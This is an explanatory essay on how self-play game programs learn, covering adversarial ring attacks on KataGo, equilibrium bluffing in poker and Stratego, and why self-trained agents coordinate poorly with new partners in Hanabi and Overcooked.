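David Wu, who created KataGo, explains the misjudgment in a comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Much of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, one step per layer. A natural way to count a long group's liberties is to pass a running total along the stones. If the total arriving from the east is three and the next stone adds one liberty, the total passed west is four. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and get added to itself, so the network may count a ring's four liberties as eight or twelve.

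Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was going on. In his tests, the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. A correct count would use more of the network's capacity and would rarely have helped in self-play, since Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand.

A later experiment weakens one part of the explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a network in which distant points can exchange information directly. Ring attacks beat it too. The researchers think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because it can explore too narrowly, as Tesauro had warned. A copy that also rates the ring as safe has no reason to attack it, so the mistake goes uncorrected for millions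 of games.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo, as well as a defence of their own that they developed by training attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds.

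| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 97% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| More attack positions added, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
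| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary, long thin ring | 81% | 512 |

The amount of search differs between rows, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The common pattern is that KataGo learned to handle the attacks it had already faced, then lost to a variant. To a person, the variants are nearly the same and equally easy to defend against.

The most recent account is Wu's own, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026). He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on so many examples, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can combine with so many other features of a fight that some arrangement will always be missing from the training games, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

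### When an odd move deserves trust

In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and expects to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and an adversary group that had seemed dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A spectator who had read about AlphaZero's sacrifices could easily mistake this one for another deep idea.

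The usual reply is that such failures are rare. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) accepts that ring positions are rare in human games but adds that an opponent can reliably create them. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The reply is a good one for move 37, because Lee was not steering AlphaGo towards a known weakness and the move came early in an otherwise normal game. In such a game, an odd move by a strong program is much more likely to be good than one by an amateur.

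A program's strength is a reason to trust its moves only in positions like those it trained on. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other strong Go programs were also vulnerable to rings. A member of Wang's team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. An opponent trying to refute a move tests it better than another program that agrees with it.

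People can also lose by finding too much meaning in a strange move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse described the match to Lantz in *Go Lives*. KataGo's first move in the first game was so odd that Shin expected it to play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He defended too much, then attacked too hard to make up for it, and lost that game. He won the next two.

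Morse had also assumed at first that KataGo was in a mode for handicap games, which favours moves that a weaker opponent will find difficult, but his later remarks suggest that the mode was off. If so, both experts saw a purpose in the move that it probably did not have. This is a second-hand account of one game, but 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes the same habit more generally: when a program leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents assume that it has an answer ready, and this affects their strategy.

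### Why a sentence is harder to judge than a move

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because claims about it are much easier to check than claims at the frontiers of science or medicine. Claims about negotiation are also hard to check. Suppose a trained agent selling rice opens with "I'd almost rather keep this bag for my family" and gets $1.80. The experimenters set both sides' limits, so they know the seller took 80 cents of the dollar available, but they don't know how the opening line affected the price. The buyer might have paid $1.80 anyway, or $1.90 to a seller who said less.

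KataGo could score 5.8 million human moves because the board and the rules are enough to test an alternative move. Researchers cannot return a human buyer to the moment before a sentence and try another. They can give the sentence to a random half of several hundred buyers and compare average prices. This is a sound test, but it measures the sentence's value only with those buyers at that point in the talks. Researchers can reset a language model playing the buyer as often as they like, but running more simulations will not correct a mistake in the model, just as more search often failed to correct KataGo's errors in evaluating rings of stones.

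Probing becomes difficult at an earlier stage, when the examples have to be labeled. A chess engine can calculate mobility for any position, but no formula measures the sincerity of an offer, so people or another model would have to label thousands of sentences, and they would often disagree. Expert judgment is still an option, and researchers have asked experts to review the play of Diplomacy agents without telling them which agent was which. But experts can be wrong about unfamiliar play, as Redmond was about move 37.

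Training an adversary is also a less certain test in a game that is not zero-sum. When KataGo loses a ring of stones and the game, it has plainly made a mistake. Now suppose a buyer learns to refuse every price above $1.05, and the rice seller, who could get $1.00 elsewhere, learns to accept $1.05. Accepting is the seller's best available reply to this buyer, because having no deal is worth five cents less. Yet the buyer takes 95 cents of the dollar at stake, which looks like a successful exploit. The record of the negotiation doesn't show whether the seller has a weakness, because that depends on what other buyers would have paid and on whether a reputation for refusing would have changed this buyer's behaviour.

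## Bluffing without words in poker and Stratego

Since 2016, programs that learned without human games have bluffed well enough to beat professional poker players, and one has beaten the most decorated player of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces. One might have expected self-play to teach bluffing badly, since deception seems to depend on guessing what another person thinks. These programs bluffed without words, which makes their skill different from lying.

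In poker, a player who faces a bet must either call (match it) or fold and give up the pot, the money already on the table. Bluffing here means play that keeps an opponent unsure of what a player holds, such as betting with worthless cards or playing a strong hand as if it were weak. Lying means asserting something false, such as saying "I have two aces" while holding worthless cards. A bet asserts nothing, because a player who bets $100 with worthless cards has in fact put $100 at risk, and everyone at the table knows that people sometimes bet with such cards.

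### The right rate of bluffing

Suppose the pot holds $1, and one player may either bet $1 or check (bet nothing). The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the caller cannot tell which. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, solve a general version of this game by finding the rates of bluffing and calling at which neither player can gain by changing their own rate.

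Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins $2 against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses $1 against an unbeatable hand, while folding wins nothing. On average, calling gains

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which is zero when q = 1/3. If more than a third of the bets are bluffs, the caller should call every time, and if fewer are, never.

Now let c be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins the $1 pot if the caller folds and loses $1 otherwise, so on average it gains

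(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

which is zero when c = 1/2. Checking a worthless hand also gains nothing, so at that rate the bettor has no reason to bluff more or less. In equilibrium, one bet in three is a bluff and the caller calls half the time. This holds as long as fewer than two thirds of the bettor's hands are unbeatable. Above that, the bettor can bet every hand and the caller should always fold.

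Poker players now learn these numbers. Card Player gives the example of 100 hands, of which 40 are worth betting for value. The player should bet those 40 and bluff with 20 of the other 60. In the simplified game, this earns the bettor $60 whatever the caller does. A caller who always folds gives up 60 pots of $1, and one who always calls loses $2 to each of the 40 strong hands and wins $1 from each of the 20 bluffs. A bettor who never bluffs earns only $40 once the caller notices and starts folding. Bluffs only break even against a caller who calls half the time, but they are worth making because they lead the caller to call strong hands too.

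This calculation needs only the pot, the bet and how often the bettor has a winning hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". The equilibrium bettor can skip that question, because no belief the caller might hold would lower the $60.

Von Neumann's model of poker also shows which weak hands to bluff with. Each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. According to *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024), if the bet equals the pot, the first player should bet with the top two ninths of hands and the bottom ninth, and check with the rest. Again, a third of the bets are bluffs. The worst hands are better for bluffing than middling ones because they have little chance of winning if nobody bets.

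### How self-play finds the rate

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve this way. Poker programs approximate an equilibrium through a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation, which Brown and Sandholm (2018) describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The program plays a hand against itself, then calculates what every other available action would have earned at each of one player's decisions. For each action, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the player's current mix of actions. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

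In the $1 game with 40 strong hands and 60 weak ones, suppose the bettor bets all the strong hands and a random half of the weak ones, while the caller calls at random half the time. Calling all 70 bets would earn the caller $20, folding every time would earn nothing, and the random mix earns $10. The regret for calling rises by 10, the regret for folding falls by 10, and the caller starts to call more. Bluffs now lose money, which raises the bettor's regret for not checking weak hands. The bettor bluffs less until calling no longer makes money, and the caller goes back to folding. Each strategy keeps changing in response to the other, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages over all rounds converge to an equilibrium. The program starts to bluff because bluffing earns more, and it has no concept of deceiving someone.

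Search during play needs more care in poker than in chess. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm explain why with rock-paper-scissors. If a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent picks each sign a third of the time, it will find that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. It may then play rock every time, which an opponent can beat by switching to paper. Because the value of a hidden action depends on how often the player chooses it, their program Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, balances those choices against one another, and then acts on the hand it has.

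### What the professionals faced

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | 4 specialists in two-player poker, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
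| Pluribus, one copy | 5 professionals at a table, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | 48 |
| Pluribus, five copies | 1 professional at a table, 2 in all | 10,000 | 32 |

DeepStack won by a larger margin than Libratus, but that does not show it is the stronger program, because Libratus played specialists in the two-player form of the game and DeepStack did not. Only 11 of DeepStack's opponents finished the 3,000 hands requested, and it beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

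Moravčík and colleagues also tested how exploitable DeepStack was. They used a program that is given an agent's exact probabilities for every action and searches for a profitable reply. It won more than three big blinds per hand from each of several earlier poker programs, which would have lost less by folding every hand, but it lost to DeepStack. The search assumes that nobody will bet again later in the hand, so a better attacker might still find a weakness, as the trained adversary did in KataGo.

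Libratus won its 20-day match in January 2017 by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built it. Its bet sizes struck people most. Scharre (2023) reports in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that it sometimes bet twenty times the pot. Daniel McAulay, one of the professionals it beat, told Wired that it split its bets into three, four or five sizes and that "No human has the ability to do that."

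The $1 game helps explain the huge bets. For a bet of b times the pot, the same algebra gives a bluffing share of b/(1 + 2b) and a calling rate of 1/(1 + b). At twenty times the pot, nearly half the bets should be bluffs, and the opponent should call about one bet in 21. Ferguson and Ferguson report that a bettor whose hand is either unbeatable or worthless should bet the maximum allowed. Real hands are seldom so clear-cut, but they can come close in the late rounds of betting.

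Self-play was only partly responsible for this style. Libratus's designers gave it a menu of bet sizes, most of them taken from those earlier poker programs commonly used, and made it change the menu between hands so that opponents had to keep adapting. Self-play determined how often it used each size with each hand. Overnight, Libratus computed better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its menu lacked. Those replies were meant to hold up against anyone, so its edge did not come from studying the professionals' weaknesses.

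Pluribus kept some human conventions and dropped others, much as AlphaGo Zero did with corner sequences. During self-play it tried "limping" (entering a hand by just matching the big blind) and gave it up in nearly every position, as good players advise. But it often ended one round of betting with a call and opened the next with a bet. Players call this a "donk bet" and associate it with weak opponents. Brown told Kotaku Australia that players usually object to it because someone who means to bet next round might as well raise now and get more money into the pot.

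Darren Elias, one of the two professionals who each faced five copies of Pluribus, thought its main strength was its ability to mix its actions at random. People try to do this too, he said in *AI program beats pros in six-player poker* (2019), but "most people just can't." If Elias is right, much of what felt inhuman about Pluribus was ordinary poker theory applied with unusual accuracy.

### Why six players did not defeat the method

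Pluribus shows that self-play can work without a theoretical guarantee of success. With more than two players, counterfactual regret minimisation need not converge to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed only to beat elite players. Pluribus did so after eight days of training on a single server that would have cost about $144 to rent.

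The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Its margin of 48 had a standard error of 25, which puts it just under two standard errors above zero. The result against Chris Ferguson was not statistically significant on its own. But Pluribus won in both formats, and its results stayed fairly steady over the 10,000 hands against tables of five professionals, who apparently found no weakness to exploit.

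A likely reason for Pluribus's success is that poker leaves little room for alliances. Two players could in principle gang up on a third, and Brown and Sandholm had earlier cited the impossibility of collusion as an advantage of two-player poker. But honest players cannot make deals, and one who goes easy on a neighbour usually just loses chips. Alliances were even harder to form in the experiment, because the professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and were paid according to their own results. The copies of Pluribus could not conspire either, because they did not know who their opponents were or adapt to them. Six-player poker under these conditions is much more like a set of two-player contests than like Diplomacy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by seating Pluribus with several professionals who were free to cooperate against it.

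### Hidden armies

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange an army, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, so a program cannot balance its play over every possibility as Pluribus does.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by not using search. Their program, DeepNash, also had no explicit model of what the opponent's pieces might be. To stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, they penalised the program for moving away from a reference strategy, trained it until its strategy settled, made the result the new reference, and repeated the process.

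DeepNash still bluffed. In one game it chased an enemy 8 with an unidentified piece, as a player would with the 10, the highest rank. The opponent attacked with the Spy, the one piece that can capture a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy because the chaser was a Scout. In another game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. The training rewarded only results, and Perolat and colleagues point out that "deception" and "bluffing" describe how a human observer might see such moves.

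DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, and DeepMind announced that Stratego had "now been mastered". Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute that claim in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

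Their own program, Ataraxos, played Niemeijer 20 times over three weeks, winning 15 games, drawing 4 and losing 1. He knew it would not adapt to him, so he could safely keep exploiting any weakness he found. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos uses search, with a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. That network learned from Ataraxos's games against itself, so it predicts where the pieces are as if every opponent played like Ataraxos, and it hardly models Niemeijer himself.

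Players who studied Ataraxos noticed that it used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider far too risky. When behind, it stalled and pestered its opponent in ways that some found rude. These observations are impressions rather than counts. The draw rule on the site that hosted the match plausibly explains the stalling, since 200 moves without a battle make a draw, and a draw is worth more than a loss. AlphaGo couldn't stall for a draw when it fell behind, and played wild moves instead.

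The method also works in other games of this kind. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by plain self-play, rewarding only wins and losses, to play an online war game where players see only part of the map. The agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. So hidden information alone no longer prevents self-play from working when two players have opposed interests.

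### What a sentence adds

An equilibrium bluffer could publish its strategy without earning less. If the caller in the $1 game learns that exactly one bet in three is a bluff, the bettor still earns $60. Catching a bluff doesn't help the caller next time either. In DeepStack's matches, every hand began with the same number of chips, so a player caught bluffing lost only the chips bet on that hand.

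Now suppose a Diplomacy player tells a neighbour, "I won't attack you this year." Unlike a bet, the promise requires no stake, so it works only if the neighbour believes it. The neighbour can also check it. When the armies move, the neighbour sees whether the player kept the promise. If the player also promised a third country to join an attack on the neighbour, the neighbour and that country can compare messages before anyone moves.

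A broken promise also has longer-lasting effects than a failed bluff. The neighbour can remember it, tell others and refuse the next deal, even one that would have helped both sides. A player known to break one promise in three could not carry on as the poker player does, because others would give less help in return for each promise. The right rate of bluffing in poker depends on the size of the pot and the bet, but the right rate of lying here, if there is one, depends on how long the players will need each other and who would hear about the lie.

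## Why self-play loses its guarantee when players need partners

Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so a program for two-player poker can ignore who its opponent is. The guarantee fails when players need partners, as they do in Diplomacy.

### Three steps to the guarantee

The guarantee rests on three claims about finite two-player zero-sum games. Certain self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, given enough computing power and memory. Equilibrium strategies from different training runs are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium a run finds. And an agent that plays its half of an equilibrium gets at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, against every opponent. In a balanced game, such as one where the players take turns going first, the value is zero and the agent can't lose on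 average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attribute self-play's success in chess, Go and poker to this fact.

Interchangeability has a short proof. If Player 1 uses a strategy from one run and Player 2 uses a strategy from another, Player 1's strategy guarantees Player 1 at least the value of the game, and Player 2's strategy holds Player 1 to at most that value. Player 1's average result must therefore equal the value, and neither player can improve on it by changing strategy alone.

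Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show a coin, and one wins a dollar if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads half the time and the opponent shows heads with probability p. On average the first player wins

½(p − (1 − p)) + ½((1 − p) − p) = 0

whatever p is. Now let each player choose between a penny and a nickel, with only heads or tails counting. One run may pick up the habit of showing pennies and another of showing nickels, but the habit has no effect on the score when the two meet.

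In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes can only help an equilibrium player. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with cooperation, using two small games. In the competitive game, the program chooses the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch that gives both players 8 points if the human plays well, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

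### Left or right

Partners can fail even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose two players choose left or right at the same time, and each scores 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If a self-play run happens to start by choosing left 51% of the time, left earns 0.51 on average and right earns 0.49, so training strengthens left until the agent always picks it. A run that starts at 49% learns to always pick right. Each agent scores 1 with a copy of itself, but both score 0 when they are paired with each other.

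Both runs converged and found the best possible score. The guarantee fails because their strategies are not interchangeable. More training would not help, because each agent already scores perfectly on the only measure used in its training.

The convergence step also weakens outside two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin and colleagues plan with versions of an algorithm called hedge, which favours actions that would have done well so far. In general games, its average play is proven to reach only a "coarse correlated equilibrium", a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action. For example, the players could both go left on half of all days and both go right on the other half, which scores 1. But if each player knows only how often to go each way, they each choose at random with equal odds and score ½ on average. In practice, hedge often comes close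 to a Nash equilibrium, but this game has more than one, so that doesn't settle which one the players reach.

### Three players and no safe strategy

The last step, the guarantee of not losing on average, can fail in a zero-sum game with three players. In one such game, Ann, Ben and Cal each secretly name one of the others. If two name each other, the third pays each of them $1. Otherwise nobody pays. The payoffs always add up to zero, but no player can guarantee losing less than $2, because the other two may name each other every time.

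One training run might end with Ann and Ben naming each other, and another with Ben and Cal naming each other. Both outcomes are equilibria. If Ann from the first run plays with Ben and Cal from the second, she still names Ben, the same choice that won her $1 a round in training, but now she loses $2 a round because Ben and Cal name each other.

In another equilibrium, all three choose at random and break even, but this doesn't protect Ann either. If Ben starts naming Cal every time, he still breaks even, but Ann loses an average of 75 cents a round and Cal gains the same amount. If Cal responds by always naming Ben, Ann loses $2 every round. If the players could haggle over how to split the $2, no alliance would be secure. When Ann and Ben left Cal out, he could offer Ann $1.50 to abandon Ben, and Ben could then outbid him.

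The number of players is therefore a poor guide to whether the guarantee holds. Dota 2 has ten heroes per match, but Bakhtin and colleagues treat it as equivalent to a two-player game because the teammates in OpenAI Five shared all their information. Self-play has no guarantee in six-player poker, but it worked anyway because players have so little chance to form alliances.

### When cheap talk is worth hearing

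Ann would do much better if she could tell Ben "name me" before each round. Messages like this, which are free to send and bind nobody, are called cheap talk. Ben has good reason to listen, because the deal benefits him too.

In matching pennies, saying "I'll show heads" is useless. If it were reliably true, the listener would gain at the speaker's expense, and the speaker would stop saying it. Either player can secure the value of the game while ignoring everything the other says, so talk between two equilibrium players doesn't change either one's average payoff. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) accordingly describes chess, Go and poker as games in which communication has no value.

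The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 what happens when interests partly align. Suppose a mechanic knows how much a customer should spend on a car, with every amount from $0 to $100 equally likely, and wants the customer to spend $10 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would add $10 to each, so the customer can't believe them. But the mechanic can still be honest with a vaguer message, such as "small job" for anything under $30 and "big job" for anything over. The customer then spends the middle of the range, $15 or $65. If the right amount is exactly $30, the mechanic wants the customer to spend $40, which is halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by switching phrases. The mechanic prefers $15 when the right amount is lower and $65 when it is higher.

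If the mechanic wanted at least $25 extra, no dividing line would work and the customer should ignore the advice. Cheap talk can carry more detail when the two sides' interests are closer.

This theory doesn't determine which words mean what. "Small job" could just as well mean a big one if both sides used it that way, and agents trained in separate runs may settle on different meanings. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which it is, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. All ten self-play agents learned to use the lamp. When agents from different runs were paired, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10, because the lit lamp meant "dog" to some agents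 and "cat" to others. Removing the barrier would have earned 5 points every time.

### Self-trained partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The players build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a scarce token on a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Experienced players use conventions to convey extra information through hints, for example that pointing out a card's colour also means "play it now".

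In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), the best separately trained agents scored 20 or more when paired with copies of themselves. They did far worse with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any other agent. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used each colour to indicate a different card to play.

The clash is not inevitable. A second type of agent in the same experiments remembered almost nothing of earlier moves and learned nearly the same conventions in every run. Hand-written programs can also fail with unfamiliar partners. The rule-based SmartBot crashed when paired with the learned agents because they made moves that its rules assumed nobody would make.

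### Training without private conventions

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) set out to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without practicing together first. In their example, two strangers choose from ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, and agents from two separate runs choose the same one about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one they can single out.

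Other-play leads agents to that lever by relabelling the game. In each training game, each copy of the agent sees the interchangeable parts under its own random labels, so one copy's lever 3 may be another's lever 7. The copies can therefore coordinate on "pull the odd one out" but not on "pull lever 3". In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so the method shuffles them.

In Hanabi, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-play, which relabels the game during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether each card was playable raised it from 2.52 to 17.65 without any relabelling, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07. The prediction task probably helps by tying the agents' play to facts about the cards.

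Other-play assumes that the designers know which parts of a game are interchangeable and that the partner has trained in the same way. Even when both assumptions hold, it can fail to single out one plan. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two players who each choose one of two levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they match the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Other-play rates the two plans as equally good, but a player who repeats will fail to match one who switches.

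Off-belief learning, the method Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, controls what an agent may infer from its partner's moves. At the first level, the agent interprets past moves as if they were random. From a hint that a card is green, it learns only that the card is green. It still expects good play from now on, so it learns to give useful hints. At the second level, the agent interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them, and so on. In theory each level has exactly one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions.

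| Training method | With its own copy | With separately trained agents | With a program that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The ordinary self-play agents differed in network design as well as in their random starting points, which makes their cross-play score look somewhat worse by comparison. The level 1 result is still remarkable because the agent scored almost 21 without any conventions. Agents at higher levels recover the remaining points by adding conventions in a predictable order.

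Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of interchangeable parts, but its users must agree on the starting assumption and the number of levels. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports competitive results with a simpler scheme that doesn't need the list either. Each level learns the best response to the level below, and all levels train at the same time.

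### What people thought of their partners

An agent that plays well with other programs may not play well with people. In the 2020 study by Hu and colleagues, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random start, so even a good cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. For rough comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for human pairs on one Hanabi website.

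In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, without telling them which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One person said of the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that people "hated" playing with the other-play agent.

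High scores with an agent did not make people prefer it. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them totalled 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most, perhaps because it did not follow the conventions they relied on.

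People rated self-trained partners more favorably in a larger trial by the same group. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people rated eight agents, and those trained by off-belief learning were among the best liked. This time, SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings. Most participants in the earlier trial were experienced players, and its novices had also rated the two about equally, so a difference in experience may explain the change. A team's score only weakly predicted the person's rating of the agent, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random.

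People reacted badly to moves that looked obviously wrong, such as discarding a card that both players knew was playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards would lower an agent's teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. This is an extrapolation, because every agent except the random one made this mistake in at most 0.5% of cases. Still, the complaint fits what players said in 2021, and Siu and colleagues connect it to AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a mistake at first. That did AlphaGo no harm, but a Hanabi partner who sees an apparent blunder may stop trusting the next hint.

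### Sharing a kitchen

In the video game Overcooked, players are cooks who share a kitchen and must coordinate their movements. In a simplified version by Carroll and colleagues, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The researchers paired each of 60 people with one of three agents: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of other agents, and one trained with a model of human play. The agent trained with the human model did significantly better overall than the other two.

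The self-trained cooking agents adapted poorly to human partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction for a given task, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agent waited for soup at one pot while the person filled a different pot that the agent never used. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the gap was smaller with real partners than in simulation.

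Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need information about people. They considered it possible but unlikely that the human model had helped merely by exposing the agent to more varied situations. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) gave that explanation strong support in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved each one before training, halfway through and at the end. Then they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to cook well with every one of them. Its partners differed in their conventions because of the random starts and in skill because of the saved stages.

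When paired with a program that imitated people, an agent trained with the new method, Fictitious Co-Play, helped deliver 10.6 soups a game. An agent trained only with fully trained partners helped deliver 4.7, so including less skilled practice partners made a large difference. In a trial with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play also outscored self-play and an agent trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. The agent trained with the human model was a weak competitor, though, because the researchers had only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the model. The trial shows that training with varied partners can work better than training with a model based on a small amount of human data, but it did not test a model based on a large amount.

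The method works only as far as the practice partners resemble the real one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup. Every agent trained to maximize the score makes onion soup, so an agent that practised with them gets in the way of a person who wants to make tomato soup. Adding more self-trained partners won't fix this, since they all pursue the same score.

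Researchers have since tried to widen the range of practice partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains each new partner to play badly with the earlier ones, which pushes it towards a different convention. In one kitchen, the resulting agent was the only one to average more with people than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The margin was just large enough to be statistically significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, an idea close to one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. When paired with programs that imitate people, agents trained this way outscored those trained by earlier methods in the five original kitchens. The trial with 73 people covered two of those kitchens.

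Language models trained separately may share conventions from the start, because they were trained on much of the same text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) pairs such models in Hanabi and in a tiny version of the game that has more than one equally good way to coordinate.

### What the rules leave out

No method that relies only on the rules can solve the game of left or right, because the rules treat the two sides alike and give strangers no basis for picking the same one. In a game with a single simultaneous choice, off-belief learning is identical to self-play, and other-play shuffles the labels, which leaves the players with a 50% chance of matching. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road in London both keep left because they know the local convention, which isn't in the rules of the game.

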